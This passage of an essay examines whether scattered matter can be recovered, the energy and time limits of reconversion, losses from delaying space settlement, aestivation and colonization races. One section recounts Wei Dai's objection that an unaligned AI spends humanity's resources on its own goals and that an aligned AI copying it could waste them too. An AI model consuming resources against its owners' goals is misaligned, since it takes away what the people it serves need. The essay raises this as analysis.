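All of this assumes that anyone with enough free energy can recover scattered matter. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a founder of ecological economics, disagreed. He thought that matter wears out much as free energy does, and that economists and physicists had ignored this because they cared only about energy. In the abstract of *The Steady State and Ecological Salvation* (1977), he announced a "novel law of thermodynamics" that would rule out a steady state even for a closed world.

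In thermodynamics, a closed system can exchange energy with its surroundings but not matter. Earth is nearly closed, since it receives sunlight and radiates heat but gains and loses little material. *The Material Entropy and the Fourth Law of Thermodynamics* (2023) defends Georgescu-Roegen's fourth law and collects several of his formulations of it. One is that matter in a closed system continuously and irrevocably passes from an available state to an unavailable one. Another is that complete recycling is impossible.

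Georgescu-Roegen was thinking of everyday wear. Friction rubs particles off machines, metal cracks with use, and pipes clog. If recyclers recover 99% of a metal each time, only 37% is left after 100 rounds and almost nothing after a thousand. Such losses would ruin the plans of people who hope to rebuild their holdings many times before settling on a use, however much energy they had saved.

But the missing metal still exists, so the law holds only if something prevents anyone from ever collecting it. Mayumi, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen who shares his concern about resources, doesn't think thermodynamics does. When a gas expands into a larger container, its entropy increases because its matter spreads out. Slowly compressing the gas reverses this by turning work into heat, which carries the entropy away. Physics therefore has no separate entropy of matter that energy can't reduce.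 Mayumi treats Earth as a heat engine that runs between the hot Sun and cold space, which can carry away the entropy from gathering any amount of scattered matter.

He also finds the law badly formulated. Georgescu-Roegen spoke of a closed system that does work forever at a constant rate, but classical thermodynamics derives its limits from ideal processes that take unlimited time and have no friction, so a statement about rates doesn't belong in that framework. An ideal heat engine is a closed system, and it can keep producing work as long as it has a hot and a cold reservoir.

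Kenneth Boulding, another economist interested in ecology, had already taken the opposite view in an essay that the 2023 defense quotes. He wrote that there is, fortunately, "no law of increasing material entropy", because people can concentrate diffuse materials if they supply energy and information. For example, they extract nitrogen from the air, magnesium from the sea and fresh water from salt water.

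Robert Ayres was the most persistent critic. In *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth* (1999), he argued that the second law sets no limit on recycling by an industrial society that has an outside source of exergy, such as the Sun, and a large stockpile of inactive materials.

Suppose an economy uses 100 tons of copper and loses one ton of it each year to dumps, soil and dust. Its recovery plants can find and process 0.1% of the lost copper per year. At first they recover far less than the economy loses, so the lost copper builds up until it reaches 1,000 tons. From then on the plants recover one ton a year, which matches the losses. The economy can continue like this indefinitely, but it needs 1,100 tons of copper to keep 100 in use. An economy with better recovery plants would need a smaller stockpile.

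In the 2005 paper, Ayres used platinum as his example of a scarce metal that people could recycle without limit, given enough available energy. He accepted Georgescu-Roegen's point that people are using up fossil fuels and other stored resources much faster than nature made them. He therefore thought the pessimists were closer to the truth than the optimists, though for the wrong reasons. But he relied partly on the claim that industry had no plausible substitute for fossil hydrocarbons as chemical building blocks. That was too pessimistic even in 2005, because chemists had known how to make methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen since the early twentieth century.

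Sá Earp and Romeiro (2015) argued that every round of production and recycling must leave some share of its "matter-energy" in the environment, because production would otherwise be a perpetual motion machine. The argument works for free energy, which every real process dissipates, but not for matter. A solar-powered recycling plant that collected every stray atom of copper wouldn't be a perpetual motion machine, because it would give off a great deal of waste heat.

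Georgescu-Roegen's worry still partly holds as a point about engineering. He observed that chemists had an ideal device for unmixing gases, a box with selective membranes, but nothing similar for liquids or solids. Membranes now work for some liquids too. Desalination plants push seawater through membranes that hold back the salt, using about three times the minimum energy. Scattered solids are still a problem. Mayumi doubts that a single method will be found for all of them, because each element has its own chemistry and each recovery takes many steps.

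Georgescu-Roegen liked to use the example of pearls from a broken necklace. Suppose a hundred pearls roll across a floor, and each could be in any of a million places. By Landauer's bound, undoing this disorder takes at least about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, roughly the energy needed to break ten chemical bonds. Someone who spends ten minutes looking for the pearls uses perhaps 100,000 joules. Thermodynamics permits the search, but the bound is hardly any help in estimating how much energy the search will take.

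### The price of scattered minerals

Mayumi suggested that the degradation of matter might only be measurable indirectly, by calculating how much matter and energy restoring it with available technology would take. Antonio and Alicia Valero, engineers at the University of Zaragoza, have done something close to this for minerals. In their book *Thanatia* (2014), they imagine a future Earth on which people have exhausted every mineral deposit and scattered the contents evenly through the crust. For each mineral, they estimate how much exergy today's technology would need to bring it from this state back to the concentration found in mines. They call this the exergy replacement cost.

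The calculation multiplies the minimum separation work by the ratio of actual to minimum energy use in real mining. The Valeros' figure is about 18 megajoules per kilogram of metal for iron ore, more than 600 for bauxite, the main ore of aluminum, and more than 500,000 for gold. Their estimates for copper have ranged from about 110 to almost 300.

Nearly all of the copper figure reflects inefficiency. Raising copper's concentration 250-fold, roughly the difference between ordinary rock and ore, takes a minimum of 0.2 megajoules per kilogram. If the Valeros are right, today's methods would need at least 500 times that. They had to extrapolate because nobody mines copper from ordinary rock, but the gap fits the pattern Sherwood found.

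These energy requirements would make it ruinous for today's economy to get its copper and gold from average rock, but they are small compared with the energy in nuclear fuel. Even by the Valeros' figure for gold, fusing a kilogram of hydrogen would release enough energy to restore about a ton of the metal. A mature civilization should need less energy, although nobody can say how much less without knowing how its machines would find and handle the scattered atoms.

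Thermodynamics therefore does not rule out convertibility, but it does mean that taking materials apart and remaking them requires free energy. Owners with a star or plenty of usable fusion fuel could do this for ordinary materials with a tiny part of their free energy. Owners with only cold iron would have no such energy source and could not rebuild much of the iron, even though they still had all its atoms.

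## The time that reconversion takes

The thermodynamic minimum energy for a process, such as 0.44 gigajoules for taking a ton of carbon dioxide out of the air, applies only if the process runs infinitely slowly. Any faster process wastes some energy. Getting rid of heat, building enough machines and moving material also take time, so a conversion that uses little energy could still finish too late.

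### Speed and waste

As with current in a wire, taking twice as long over a slow process often halves the wasted work. If a job takes a time *τ*, the work it needs is roughly

*W* ≈ *W*_min + *C*/*τ*,

where *C* depends on the job and the machine. If the formula holds throughout, a job that wastes 1,000 times the minimum work when it takes a year would waste only about as much as the minimum itself when spread over 1,000 years.

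Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, worked out how small the waste can be when a machine erases one bit. Their bit is a tiny particle that can sit on the left or right of a barrier, and erasing it means making sure that the particle ends up on the left. Random collisions make the particle wander, at a rate given by its diffusion coefficient *D*. The variance Var(*x*) measures how widely its position is spread. If the experimenter can shape the forces on the particle at will, the least average work satisfies

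ln 2 + Var(*x*)/(2*Dτ*) ≤ *W*/*k*_B*T* ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(*x*)/(*Dτ*).

The ln 2 is Landauer's limit, and the other terms are the extra energy that a faster erasure needs. Var(*x*)/*D* is roughly the time the particle would need to wander across the memory by itself. An erasure that takes 100 times Var(*x*)/*D* can come within 3% of Landauer's limit, while one that takes a hundredth of Var(*x*)/*D* needs more than 70 times the limit.

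The waste in the two bounds differs by a factor of four because the particle moves different distances. A slow erasure leaves the particle spread over the left side as it normally would be. The least wasteful fast erasure pushes it just past the barrier, about half as far, and the waste grows with the square of the distance.

In the glass-bead experiment by Bérut and colleagues, the excess over Landauer's limit was 5.7 times the optimum, and in two other experiments it was about three and four times the optimum. The best procedures need sudden jumps in the forces, which laboratory equipment probably can't reproduce exactly. A companion paper, *Optimal finite-time bit erasure under full control* (2020), notes that no practical system meets the condition for reaching the limit.

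Going more slowly doesn't always reduce waste. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements on computer memory cells in which the heat rose in proportion to the duration. Any machine that draws power the whole time it is switched on has a loss of this kind. If a job has both a loss that falls with its duration *τ* and one that rises with it, the total waste is *a*/*τ* + *bτ*, which is smallest when *τ* = √(*a*/*b*). For example, a factory might lose 1,000 megajoules to haste if it finished a job in one year, plus 10 megajoules a year to pumps and cooling. Its total waste would be lowest, at 200 megajoules, if it took ten years.

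At the other extreme, Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, studied a bit stored as the presence or absence of a particle in a single quantum state. Their result suggests that the shortest timescale for erasing it is *ħ*/*k*_B*T*, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. At room temperature this is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so fundamental physics allows very fast erasure.

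Owners can also save energy without finishing later by using more machines. A thousand machines that each work at a thousandth of the speed finish on the same date and waste far less energy on speed, but the extra machines have to be built first.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate how long it would take to turn the planet Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. They wanted to show that a civilization could easily power the launch of self-copying probes to other galaxies. Their estimate rests on five assumptions:

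- The machines start with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury.
- Collectors in orbit deliver a third of the solar energy they catch to Mercury as useful power.
- A tenth of that power throws material into space, while the rest goes into breaking chemical bonds, reprocessing and losses.
- The machines take five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in the right orbit.
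- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

New collectors provide power to lift more material from Mercury, and that material is made into more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the planet would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

A rough calculation shows why the growth is so fast. Sunlight near Mercury delivers about 9 kilowatts per square meter, so the first panels produce about 3 billion watts at one-third efficiency. Lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about nine megajoules, so a tenth of the panels' power can lift 34 kilograms a second, or more than five million tons in five years. Half of that material is enough for almost 700 square kilometers of collectors at about four kilograms per square meter. Six rounds of such growth would produce enough collectors to surround the Sun.

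The result therefore depends mostly on the five-year processing time. If processing took six months, the whole job would take about five years. Starting with ten times as many panels would save only about two years.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to automate any task they can perform and to reproduce anything that happens in nature. They acknowledge that it is much easier to show that a machine is compatible with physics than to say when, or whether, anyone could build it. The collector they describe is also simple and could be little more than a thin metal film on a frame. Making one from rock is much easier than making a hospital from old machinery.

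### Waste heat

Near the end of the job, a large part of the Sun's output would be going to Mercury, and much of it would turn into heat. A planet in space loses heat mainly by radiating it. An object with surface area *A* and absolute temperature *T* can radiate at most

*P* = *σAT*⁴,

where *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant.

The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* applies this formula to Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. If all the Sun's power became heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant solid the post considers melts at around 4,000 kelvin, so the launchers would melt long before the surface got that hot.

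The table shows how long it would take to overcome Mercury's gravity if the surface could get no hotter than a given temperature. It assumes, as the blog post does, that the machinery produces one joule of heat for each joule of lifting work, and it ignores the fact that the planet's surface would shrink.

| Highest surface temperature | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|
| 1,000 kelvin | 14,000 years |
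| 2,000 kelvin | 850 years |
| 3,000 kelvin | 170 years |
| 4,000 kelvin | 53 years |

The same limit would have a greater effect on Earth. The Sun emits enough energy in about a week to take the planet apart, but at 2,000 kelvin the disassembly would take about 17,000 years.

If better launchers turned only 1% of the energy into heat on the planet, the 850 years would shrink to about nine. Owners could also do the chemical processing in space, make thinner collectors so that they needed less of the planet, or start with asteroids. For a given density, the energy that binds a body together grows with the fifth power of its radius, but its surface area grows only with the square, so small bodies can shed the heat of being dismantled much faster. One of the blog post's wilder ideas is to use heat to drive material off the planet. At 97,000 kelvin, iron atoms would move fast enough to escape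 from Mercury, but the owners would then have to collect them.

Wire spread through space has far more surface area per kilogram than a planet, so heat would be less of a problem when rebuilding it. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, rebuilding an Earth's mass of wire would take the Sun's entire output for 18 days. If the machines needed 100 times as much energy, the work would take about five years, provided the owners already had enough collectors and machines.

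### How fast machines can multiply

Machines that can copy themselves could build up an enormous stock in relatively few doublings. Sixty doublings would turn a 500-ton machine into a stock that weighed more than Mercury. In 1980, Freitas designed a self-copying space probe with a replicator of about that weight, which would need 500 years to make one copy, largely because it would gather fuel slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg consider his assumptions extraordinarily conservative. Even at that rate, 60 doublings would take only 30,000 years.

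Researchers have recently made much shorter estimates for machines on Earth. *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes one based on input-output tables. These tables record what each industry buys from the others. The estimate is that if labor were free, a self-replicating economy could double roughly once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. At that rate, 60 doublings would take about 60 years, although the estimate does not cover mines on Mercury.

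In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide such growth into three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over physical work and build more robots. In the last stage, nanotechnology could eventually allow the amount of physical labor to double in days. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling. At that rate, 60 doublings would take about 14 months.

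Production of some robots is already doubling in less than a year, though from a small base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. It estimates that they also made 81,000 four-legged robots, with production doubling every ten months. This growth is weak evidence for self-replication, because people design the robots, run the factories and supply the parts. New industries can also grow quickly for a few years before they run short of customers or materials.

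A reader who commented on *The industrial explosion* argued that Davidson and Hadshar may have significantly underestimated the shortest possible doubling time for solar-powered factories, because of the energy such factories need. As a rough guide, the collectors can't reproduce their own mass faster than

energy needed to make a kilogram ÷ power supplied by a kilogram.

Near Mercury, a collector that weighs four kilograms per square meter and turns a third of the sunlight into useful power supplies about 760 watts per kilogram. If making each kilogram takes 100 megajoules, the collector needs a day and a half to supply the energy for its own replacement. On Earth, with its nights, clouds and weaker sunlight, a solar panel might supply an average of four watts per kilogram. At the same energy per kilogram, it would need about 290 days, and longer if it also had to supply energy for building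 other machines.

Weekly doubling on Earth would therefore require much lighter collectors or a different energy source. Living things show that lightweight collectors can work. Some duckweeds, which are tiny floating plants, double in less than two days in good conditions. But they make only more duckweed, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a factory could copy itself.

### Distance

Owners can rebuild things in many places at once, but they can't bring material or instructions to those places faster than light. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to Earth and 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that even at light speed it would take 30 billion years to reach half of all the galaxies still within reach, and 60 billion to reach 90% of them. A conversion that took 30 years after arrival, or even 30,000, would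 add almost nothing to the travel time.

Travelers could also decide during the journey, or people at home could decide while the ships were on their way and radio the decision to them. A message sent a thousand years after the ships left would still reach nearly all the same galaxies. But Ord points out that because the universe is expanding, a traveler who goes more than half the greatest reachable distance can never return or send a signal home. Seven eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that point, and people at home could never find out whether anyone there had carried out their decision.

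### What a delay loses

Christiano argues that people's decisions might shift the start of space colonization by decades, while astronomical events take "millions of millennia". A century of deliberation before anyone puts resources to their final use is very short compared with astronomical timescales.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) can leave the opposite impression, that nothing is more urgent than starting to settle space at once. He supposes that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support ten billion people. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean about 30 trillion fewer lives. His figures for simulated minds are far higher.

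Ord's cosmology makes it possible to compare the two views. In the standard model of the universe, expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep moving beyond the range of anything that leaves Earth. Ord calls the region that a signal could still reach the affectable universe. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. If distances are measured on a map that leaves out the expansion of space, its radius shrinks by about one light-year per year. Since volume is proportional to the cube of the radius *r*, the fraction lost each year is about

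3/*r* = 3/16,500,000,000,

or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, and puts the loss at about three galaxies a year.

| Delay | Fraction of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million (0.000002%) | 300 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million (0.00002%) | 3,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) | 3 million |

A delay of about 50 million years would lose 1%, and a delay of a billion years would lose about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity binds together around our own, would remain within reach. The percentages are nearly the same for ships travelling at any steady speed above about 2% of the speed of light.

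By Ord's lowest estimate of the number of stars, the 300 galaxies lost in a century contain about 15 trillion of them. This is an enormous loss because the total is enormous, but the total also multiplies everything that people could gain by waiting. Suppose they have a probability *p* of using the reachable universe well, and a delay raises this by Δ*p* but loses a fraction *δ* of the galaxies. For small changes, the delay is worthwhile in expectation if

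Δ*p*/*p* > *δ*.

The number of galaxies cancels out. For a delay of 1,000 years, *δ* is one in five million, so raising the chance of success from 50% to over 50.00001% would make up for the delay. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because what matters is the relative loss.

Bostrom reached much the same conclusion in 2003, arguing that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By Ord's figures, such a delay would put about 0.2% of the galaxies out of reach. So Bostrom and Christiano agree in practice about delay, even though Bostrom's count of lost lives makes it sound intolerable.

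People who wait could also build faster ships. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 50% of light speed could reach 116 million galaxies, while probes launched at 80% of light speed could reach 762 million. People who waited a million years for the faster probes would lose about one galaxy in 5,000 to the expansion of the universe but still reach more than six times as many.

These losses come from cosmic expansion alone and don't include the fuel that stars burn in the meantime. They depend on a model that Ord says is not settled science. If expansion doesn't keep accelerating, the limits he describes may not apply. Owners who only want to use the solar system or the Milky Way lose nothing to expansion in any case, because gravity holds each of these together.

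A civilization that mainly wanted to compute might even gain by waiting. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it could perform up to 10³⁰ times as many computations in the far future, because the universe will be colder and erasing a bit will take less energy. Bennett and colleagues dispute this, arguing that a civilization can already dispose of its computers' entropy just as efficiently by transferring it to parts of the universe that are far from equilibrium.

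### When delay matters

A delay that would hardly matter in an empty universe can leave a group with nothing if it has a rival. If two groups have equally fast ships and one leaves the same place a thousand years earlier, it will reach every galaxy first. The later group loses only one galaxy in five million to cosmic expansion, but it may find all the rest occupied.

Much shorter delays matter while industries are growing. If two groups each double their machinery every year, one with a ten-year head start has about 1,000 times as much machinery until it reaches some limit. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world in this way. A group that has to spend ten years turning wire into useful machines could therefore fall far behind one that built what it needed from the beginning, even if the conversion used hardly any energy.

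Some ends also have deadlines. A machine for deflecting an asteroid, for example, has to be ready before the impact. Other ends lose value gradually. To someone who discounts the future by 1% a year, a project delayed by a century is worth 63% less. Ord's comparison assumes that a good use of a galaxy is worth as much a million years from now as it is today, an assumption many people would reject.

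People may also die before the conversion finishes. About 60 million die each year, and those who die before it finishes can't benefit from it, even if the delay barely reduces humanity's long-term prospects. Bostrom recognized that speed matters much more to someone who cares mainly about people who already exist than to a utilitarian who counts all possible future lives equally. Even Armstrong and Sandberg's fast schedule is long for people already alive, since a person who was 60 when the machines started on Mercury would be 91 when they finished. Medicine at technological maturity might extend lives enough to make such waits acceptable, but only for people who lived long enough to receive it.

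## Energy spent before the ends are chosen

Owners who put off choosing their ends must still live, think and defend themselves while they wait, and they can never recover the free energy they dissipate. Waiting therefore keeps their options open only if they spend little of their free energy in the meantime.

### Wei Dai's objection

In a comment on Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai described how an aligned AI could spend too much by copying an unaligned one. An unaligned AI may use up resources that would serve human goals to get resources that serve its own. An aligned AI that copies this strategy uses up the same kinds of resources before humans have worked out what their goals are. For example, if a rival burns all its fusion fuel to refine iron for paperclips and the aligned AI does the same, its owners would have just as much iron as the rival but might later discover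 that they had wanted the fuel.

Dai withdrew the objection in the same comment. He quoted Christiano's description of the arrangement as "an interim solution", which people would expect to replace before they reached most of the universe's resources, perhaps within 1,000 years. The copying AI could then waste only what it reached before being replaced. Even at nearly the speed of light, nobody could get more than 1,000 light-years from home in that time. Roughly ten million stars lie within that distance, at most about one in ten thousand of the Milky Way's stars.

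The concession is less convincing for nearby things that are hard to replace. If an AI copied a rival's plan to cover the Amazon with solar panels, nearly every atom of the forest would remain on Earth, but nobody could recreate its species without a record of them.

Elsewhere in the thread, Christiano explained that he was imagining an AI that looks for a plan that helps with a variety of long-term goals and avoids consequences its users considered seriously bad, rather than one that literally observes and imitates its rival. Such an AI would have a reason to conserve resources that many goals require. Dai asked what would happen if the users failed to realize that some resource was valuable. He compared them to a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person may know that the opponent is taking better positions, but can keep up only by handing every decision to another AI. This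 worry is weaker for free energy than for most resources, because everybody knows that almost every goal requires it.

### What the Sun loses

Owners who stay in the solar system lose some energy even if they do nothing, because the Sun keeps shining. It emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so by *E* = *mc*² it loses about 4.3 billion kilograms per second. That is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its mass per year, or 7 × 10⁻¹¹ in 1,000 years.

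For anyone who relies on fusion, the loss is a larger fraction of the available energy. The Sun can convert only about 0.07% of its mass to energy by fusion over its ten-billion-year life, and a thousand years of sunlight is one ten-millionth of that total. A civilization that could also mine and fuse the hydrogen the Sun will leave unburned would have about eight times as much fuel, so the same sunlight would be a smaller fraction of its supply.

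| What the owners can use | Lost in 1,000 years | Lost in 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's whole mass | 1 part in 15 billion | 1 part in 15 million |
| All its hydrogen, by fusion | 1 part in 75 million | 1 part in 75,000 |
| Only the hydrogen it will burn by itself | 1 part in 10 million | 1 part in 10,000 |

The Sun loses this energy whether or not anybody uses it, so owners who run everything on sunlight add nothing to the loss. At today's rate, humanity would use in 1,000 years what the Sun emits in less than two thousandths of a second. To use up 1% of the Sun's hydrogen in 1,000 years, the owners would have to fuse it more than 700,000 times as fast as the Sun does. They would then need a sphere about 50 times as wide as Neptune's orbit to radiate the heat away at room temperature.

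Steady growth could change this within 2,000 years. If energy use grew by 3% a year from its present level, sunlight would be enough for about 1,000 years. Roughly 750 years after that, the owners would have fused all the hydrogen in the Sun, assuming they could get rid of the heat.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilization could have a strong reason to save its energy for much longer. They were looking for an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens although the universe seems to have had plenty of time to produce them. Their aestivation hypothesis is that old civilizations are asleep and waiting for the universe to cool. (Aestivation is the summer equivalent of hibernation.)

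The argument assumes that whatever a civilization values, such as a large number of happy minds, requires computation. Even a reversible computer has to erase its errors, and by Landauer's bound the minimum energy this takes is proportional to *T*, the temperature of the place that receives the heat. For a large civilization, Sandberg and colleagues take that place to be the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at about 2.7 kelvin.

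The expansion of the universe makes this radiation cool exponentially. After about 1.4 trillion years, it will be colder than the faint radiation that accelerating expansion should produce, which sets a temperature floor of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A joule would then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it is today. If a future civilization could turn the Earth's mass into energy at that point, it could do more computing than by converting the whole observable universe now.

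The temperature floor also gives the civilization a reason to stop waiting. If the universe cooled forever at the same rate, saving the energy a little longer would always be better, and the civilization would never use it.

In practice, the gain would be much smaller. Near the temperature floor, a civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues suggest 10⁻⁸ kelvin as a more realistic target, because below that temperature most errors come from quantum tunneling, which further cooling doesn't prevent. The background radiation will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years. A joule could then erase about 270 million times as many bits as it can today.

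### One bit of negentropy for one bit of error

Bennett and colleagues think the argument confuses energy with free energy. They first summarized the argument in their own words, and Sandberg confirmed that the summary was fair. They then built a model in which the conclusion is true, to find which assumption leads to that conclusion.

The model has a memory tape that gradually fills with random errors and a machine that erases them. The machine can release heat into a very large bath that cools over time, like the background radiation. It draws power from a store that can do a lot of work but can't absorb appreciable entropy, so all the entropy from the tape has to go into the bath. Erasing *N* bits takes *NkT* ln 2 of work, where *T* is the bath's temperature, so the civilization can erase more bits if it waits for the bath to cool.

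Bennett and colleagues object that a civilization in the real universe would not have to rely on such a strange store. Ordinary matter can absorb entropy as long as it is not yet in equilibrium. Suppose the owners have two metal blocks, one at 400 kelvin and one at 100, and that warming either by one kelvin takes 1,000 joules. A heat engine running between the blocks can drive the eraser, which moves entropy from the tape into the blocks. If no energy leaves the blocks, both end up at 250 kelvin, and their total entropy rises by

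1,000 × [ln(250/400) + ln(250/100)] ≈ 446 joules per kelvin.

Each erased bit accounts for *k* ln 2 of this, so the blocks can absorb about 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits. The calculation doesn't involve the temperature of the sky. In general, the number of bits a store can erase is its negentropy divided by *k* ln 2, or one bit of error per bit of negentropy, and this ratio will be the same in a trillion years.

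Once both blocks are at 250 kelvin, they can't erase anything more by themselves, but they could still release heat into a colder sky. For a store with heat capacity *C* and temperature *T*_R, and a sky at temperature *T*, Bennett and colleagues derive the greatest possible number of erasures as

*N* = (*C* / *k* ln 2) × (*T*_R/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*_R/*T*)).

The two blocks together have a heat capacity of 2,000 joules per kelvin. They can erase 2.0 × 10²⁸ bits with the sky at 2.5 kelvin, slightly colder than now, and 2.1 × 10²⁹ bits with the sky at 0.25 kelvin. Waiting does help at this stage, since a sky ten times as cold allows about ten times as many erasures.

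An owner who starts early and continues as the sky cools can't get the same total as one who waits. The yield from a small temperature drop is proportional to the square of the drop, so making the steps half as large doubles their number but cuts the yield of each to a quarter, which halves the total. If the owner used up the temperature difference at 2.5 kelvin and then ran the eraser again after every 1% of further cooling, it would take about 230 more rounds to bring the blocks to 0.25 kelvin. Those rounds would add only about 2 × 10²⁴ erasures, almost nothing compared with the first round.

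But using the temperature difference *between* the blocks early doesn't reduce the total number of erasures, because all of the energy is still in the blocks as heat. In this example, the total is exactly the same as if the owner had left the blocks at 400 and 100 kelvin until the sky was cold. A civilization "eats the seed corn", as Bennett and colleagues put it, only when it lets entropy escape into a sky that is still too warm.

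Even a civilization whose matter has all reached one temperature need not wait if there is more matter to claim. It could build a large empty container, trap some background radiation inside and use it as a new cold reservoir. Waiting is therefore useful only once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and that matter is all at one temperature. The present universe, in which hot stars shine into cold space, is very far from this condition.

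Bennett and colleagues have the stronger thermodynamic argument, but their alternative would be hard to carry out. To compute now and lose nothing, a civilization would have to store its waste heat, perhaps for a trillion years, whereas ordinary machines in space radiate heat into the sky. In the example with the blocks, the cold sky allows thousands of times as many erasures as the original difference between the blocks. A civilization that could store fuel for a long time but not heat would therefore still have a reason to wait. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model is crude, citing the limits of insulation and the slow exchange of heat with a thinning background. They say it's unclear whether waiting would bring any benefit in a realistic model of the universe.

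The dispute matters less for the losses from an interim period than one might expect from the factor of 10³⁰. People who use one ten-millionth of their fuel before they choose their ends lose one ten-millionth of their later computing, however much computing a joule provides by then. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, these people may gain enormously by waiting longer, but the fraction they lose in the first thousand years is the same.

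### Fuel for expansion

Owners may also want to claim other stars before they decide what to do with them. The energy this takes depends mostly on the speed of travel. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers slow expansion by small robotic probes. A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly the energy released by fusing 70 grams of hydrogen. Sending one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years would take less than a thousandth of the energy that humanity uses in a year. This estimate excludes launch losses and the energy needed to slow down.

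The energy rises steeply near the speed of light. A kilogram moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of

(*γ* − 1)*c*², where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Joules per kilogram | Hydrogen to fuse per kilogram sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 × 10¹² | 7 grams |
| 10% | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.7 kilograms |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 22 kilograms |
| 80% | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ | 94 kilograms |
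| 99% | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 860 kilograms |
| 99.9% | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 3,000 kilograms |

Even the high speeds would use little of the available energy if the ships were small. With perfect engines, sending a 500-ton probe at 99% of light speed toward each of the 20 billion galaxies still within reach would take less than a hundred-billionth of the Sun's hydrogen.

Moving the resources themselves takes much more energy. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilization that brings distant matter home before cosmic expansion carries it out of reach. The best possible rocket turns part of its own mass into light and sends the light out behind it. Such a rocket keeps 58% of its mass if it reaches half the speed of light, and a third if it reaches 80% of light speed.

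Sandberg and colleagues find that at most 35% of the mass in the whole reachable region would arrive. Allowing for the time the civilization needs to travel out before it can send anything back reduces this to 7.7%. The civilization would still end up with about 2,700 times the mass of its home supercluster, so it might consider the loss worthwhile. But if it can't use thin gas and dark matter as fuel, the yield falls by another factor of a hundred. Owners who start such a project before choosing their ends are assuming that they will want a large mass in one place. If they later want only many separate communities, they will have burned most of their mass for nothing.

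### Races that burn what they claim

Competition could make owners spend far more energy than they would alone. The economist Robin Hanson studied this in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds toward other oases. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so whoever arrives first gets them. The colonies also differ in what they want, and eventually only those whose behavior keeps them ahead remain at the frontier.

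The race uses up any surplus on the frontier. Suppose colonies there could regularly produce two successful successors each. Some of them could give up the extra successor in order to launch earlier or fly further, and their descendants would pull ahead of the others. This continues until frontier colonies have nothing left to give up, at which point

number of seeds launched × chance that each succeeds = 1.

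However rich an oasis is, then, its frontier colony founds just one new colony with all the seeds it sends, and the rest are lost on the way. Tougher seeds are extremely valuable in such a race. If one plain seed in a trillion survives the journey, then one in a million survives with half the risk per light-year, and one in a thousand with a quarter of the risk. Hanson therefore reckons that a trillion plain seeds are worth as much as a million seeds with half the risk.

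The model predicts that the race would leave a lot of resources behind, although the paper's title suggests that it burns everything. Colonists in a hurry don't stay for slow projects, and those who fall behind want to leave quickly and catch up. Hanson thinks such a wave of colonists could already have passed through our part of the universe and left large quiet regions with "vast unused resources". The race consumes what a colony can quickly turn into seeds, which might be a small part of a star's fuel. People who arrived later could use the rest.

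How long those leftovers would last is uncertain. In a 1998 email exchange, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* that he doubted they would stay untouched for very long, but that somebody would have to work out a model to see.

The result also depends on the length of each journey. In Hanson's model, the hops are short compared with the whole region, so selection can favor speed over many generations. *Space races* contrasts this with the long-range plan in which one solar system launches probes directly to distant galaxies. That plan needs few generations and limited resources, but it isn't designed for maximum speed, so competition within the civilization might change it.

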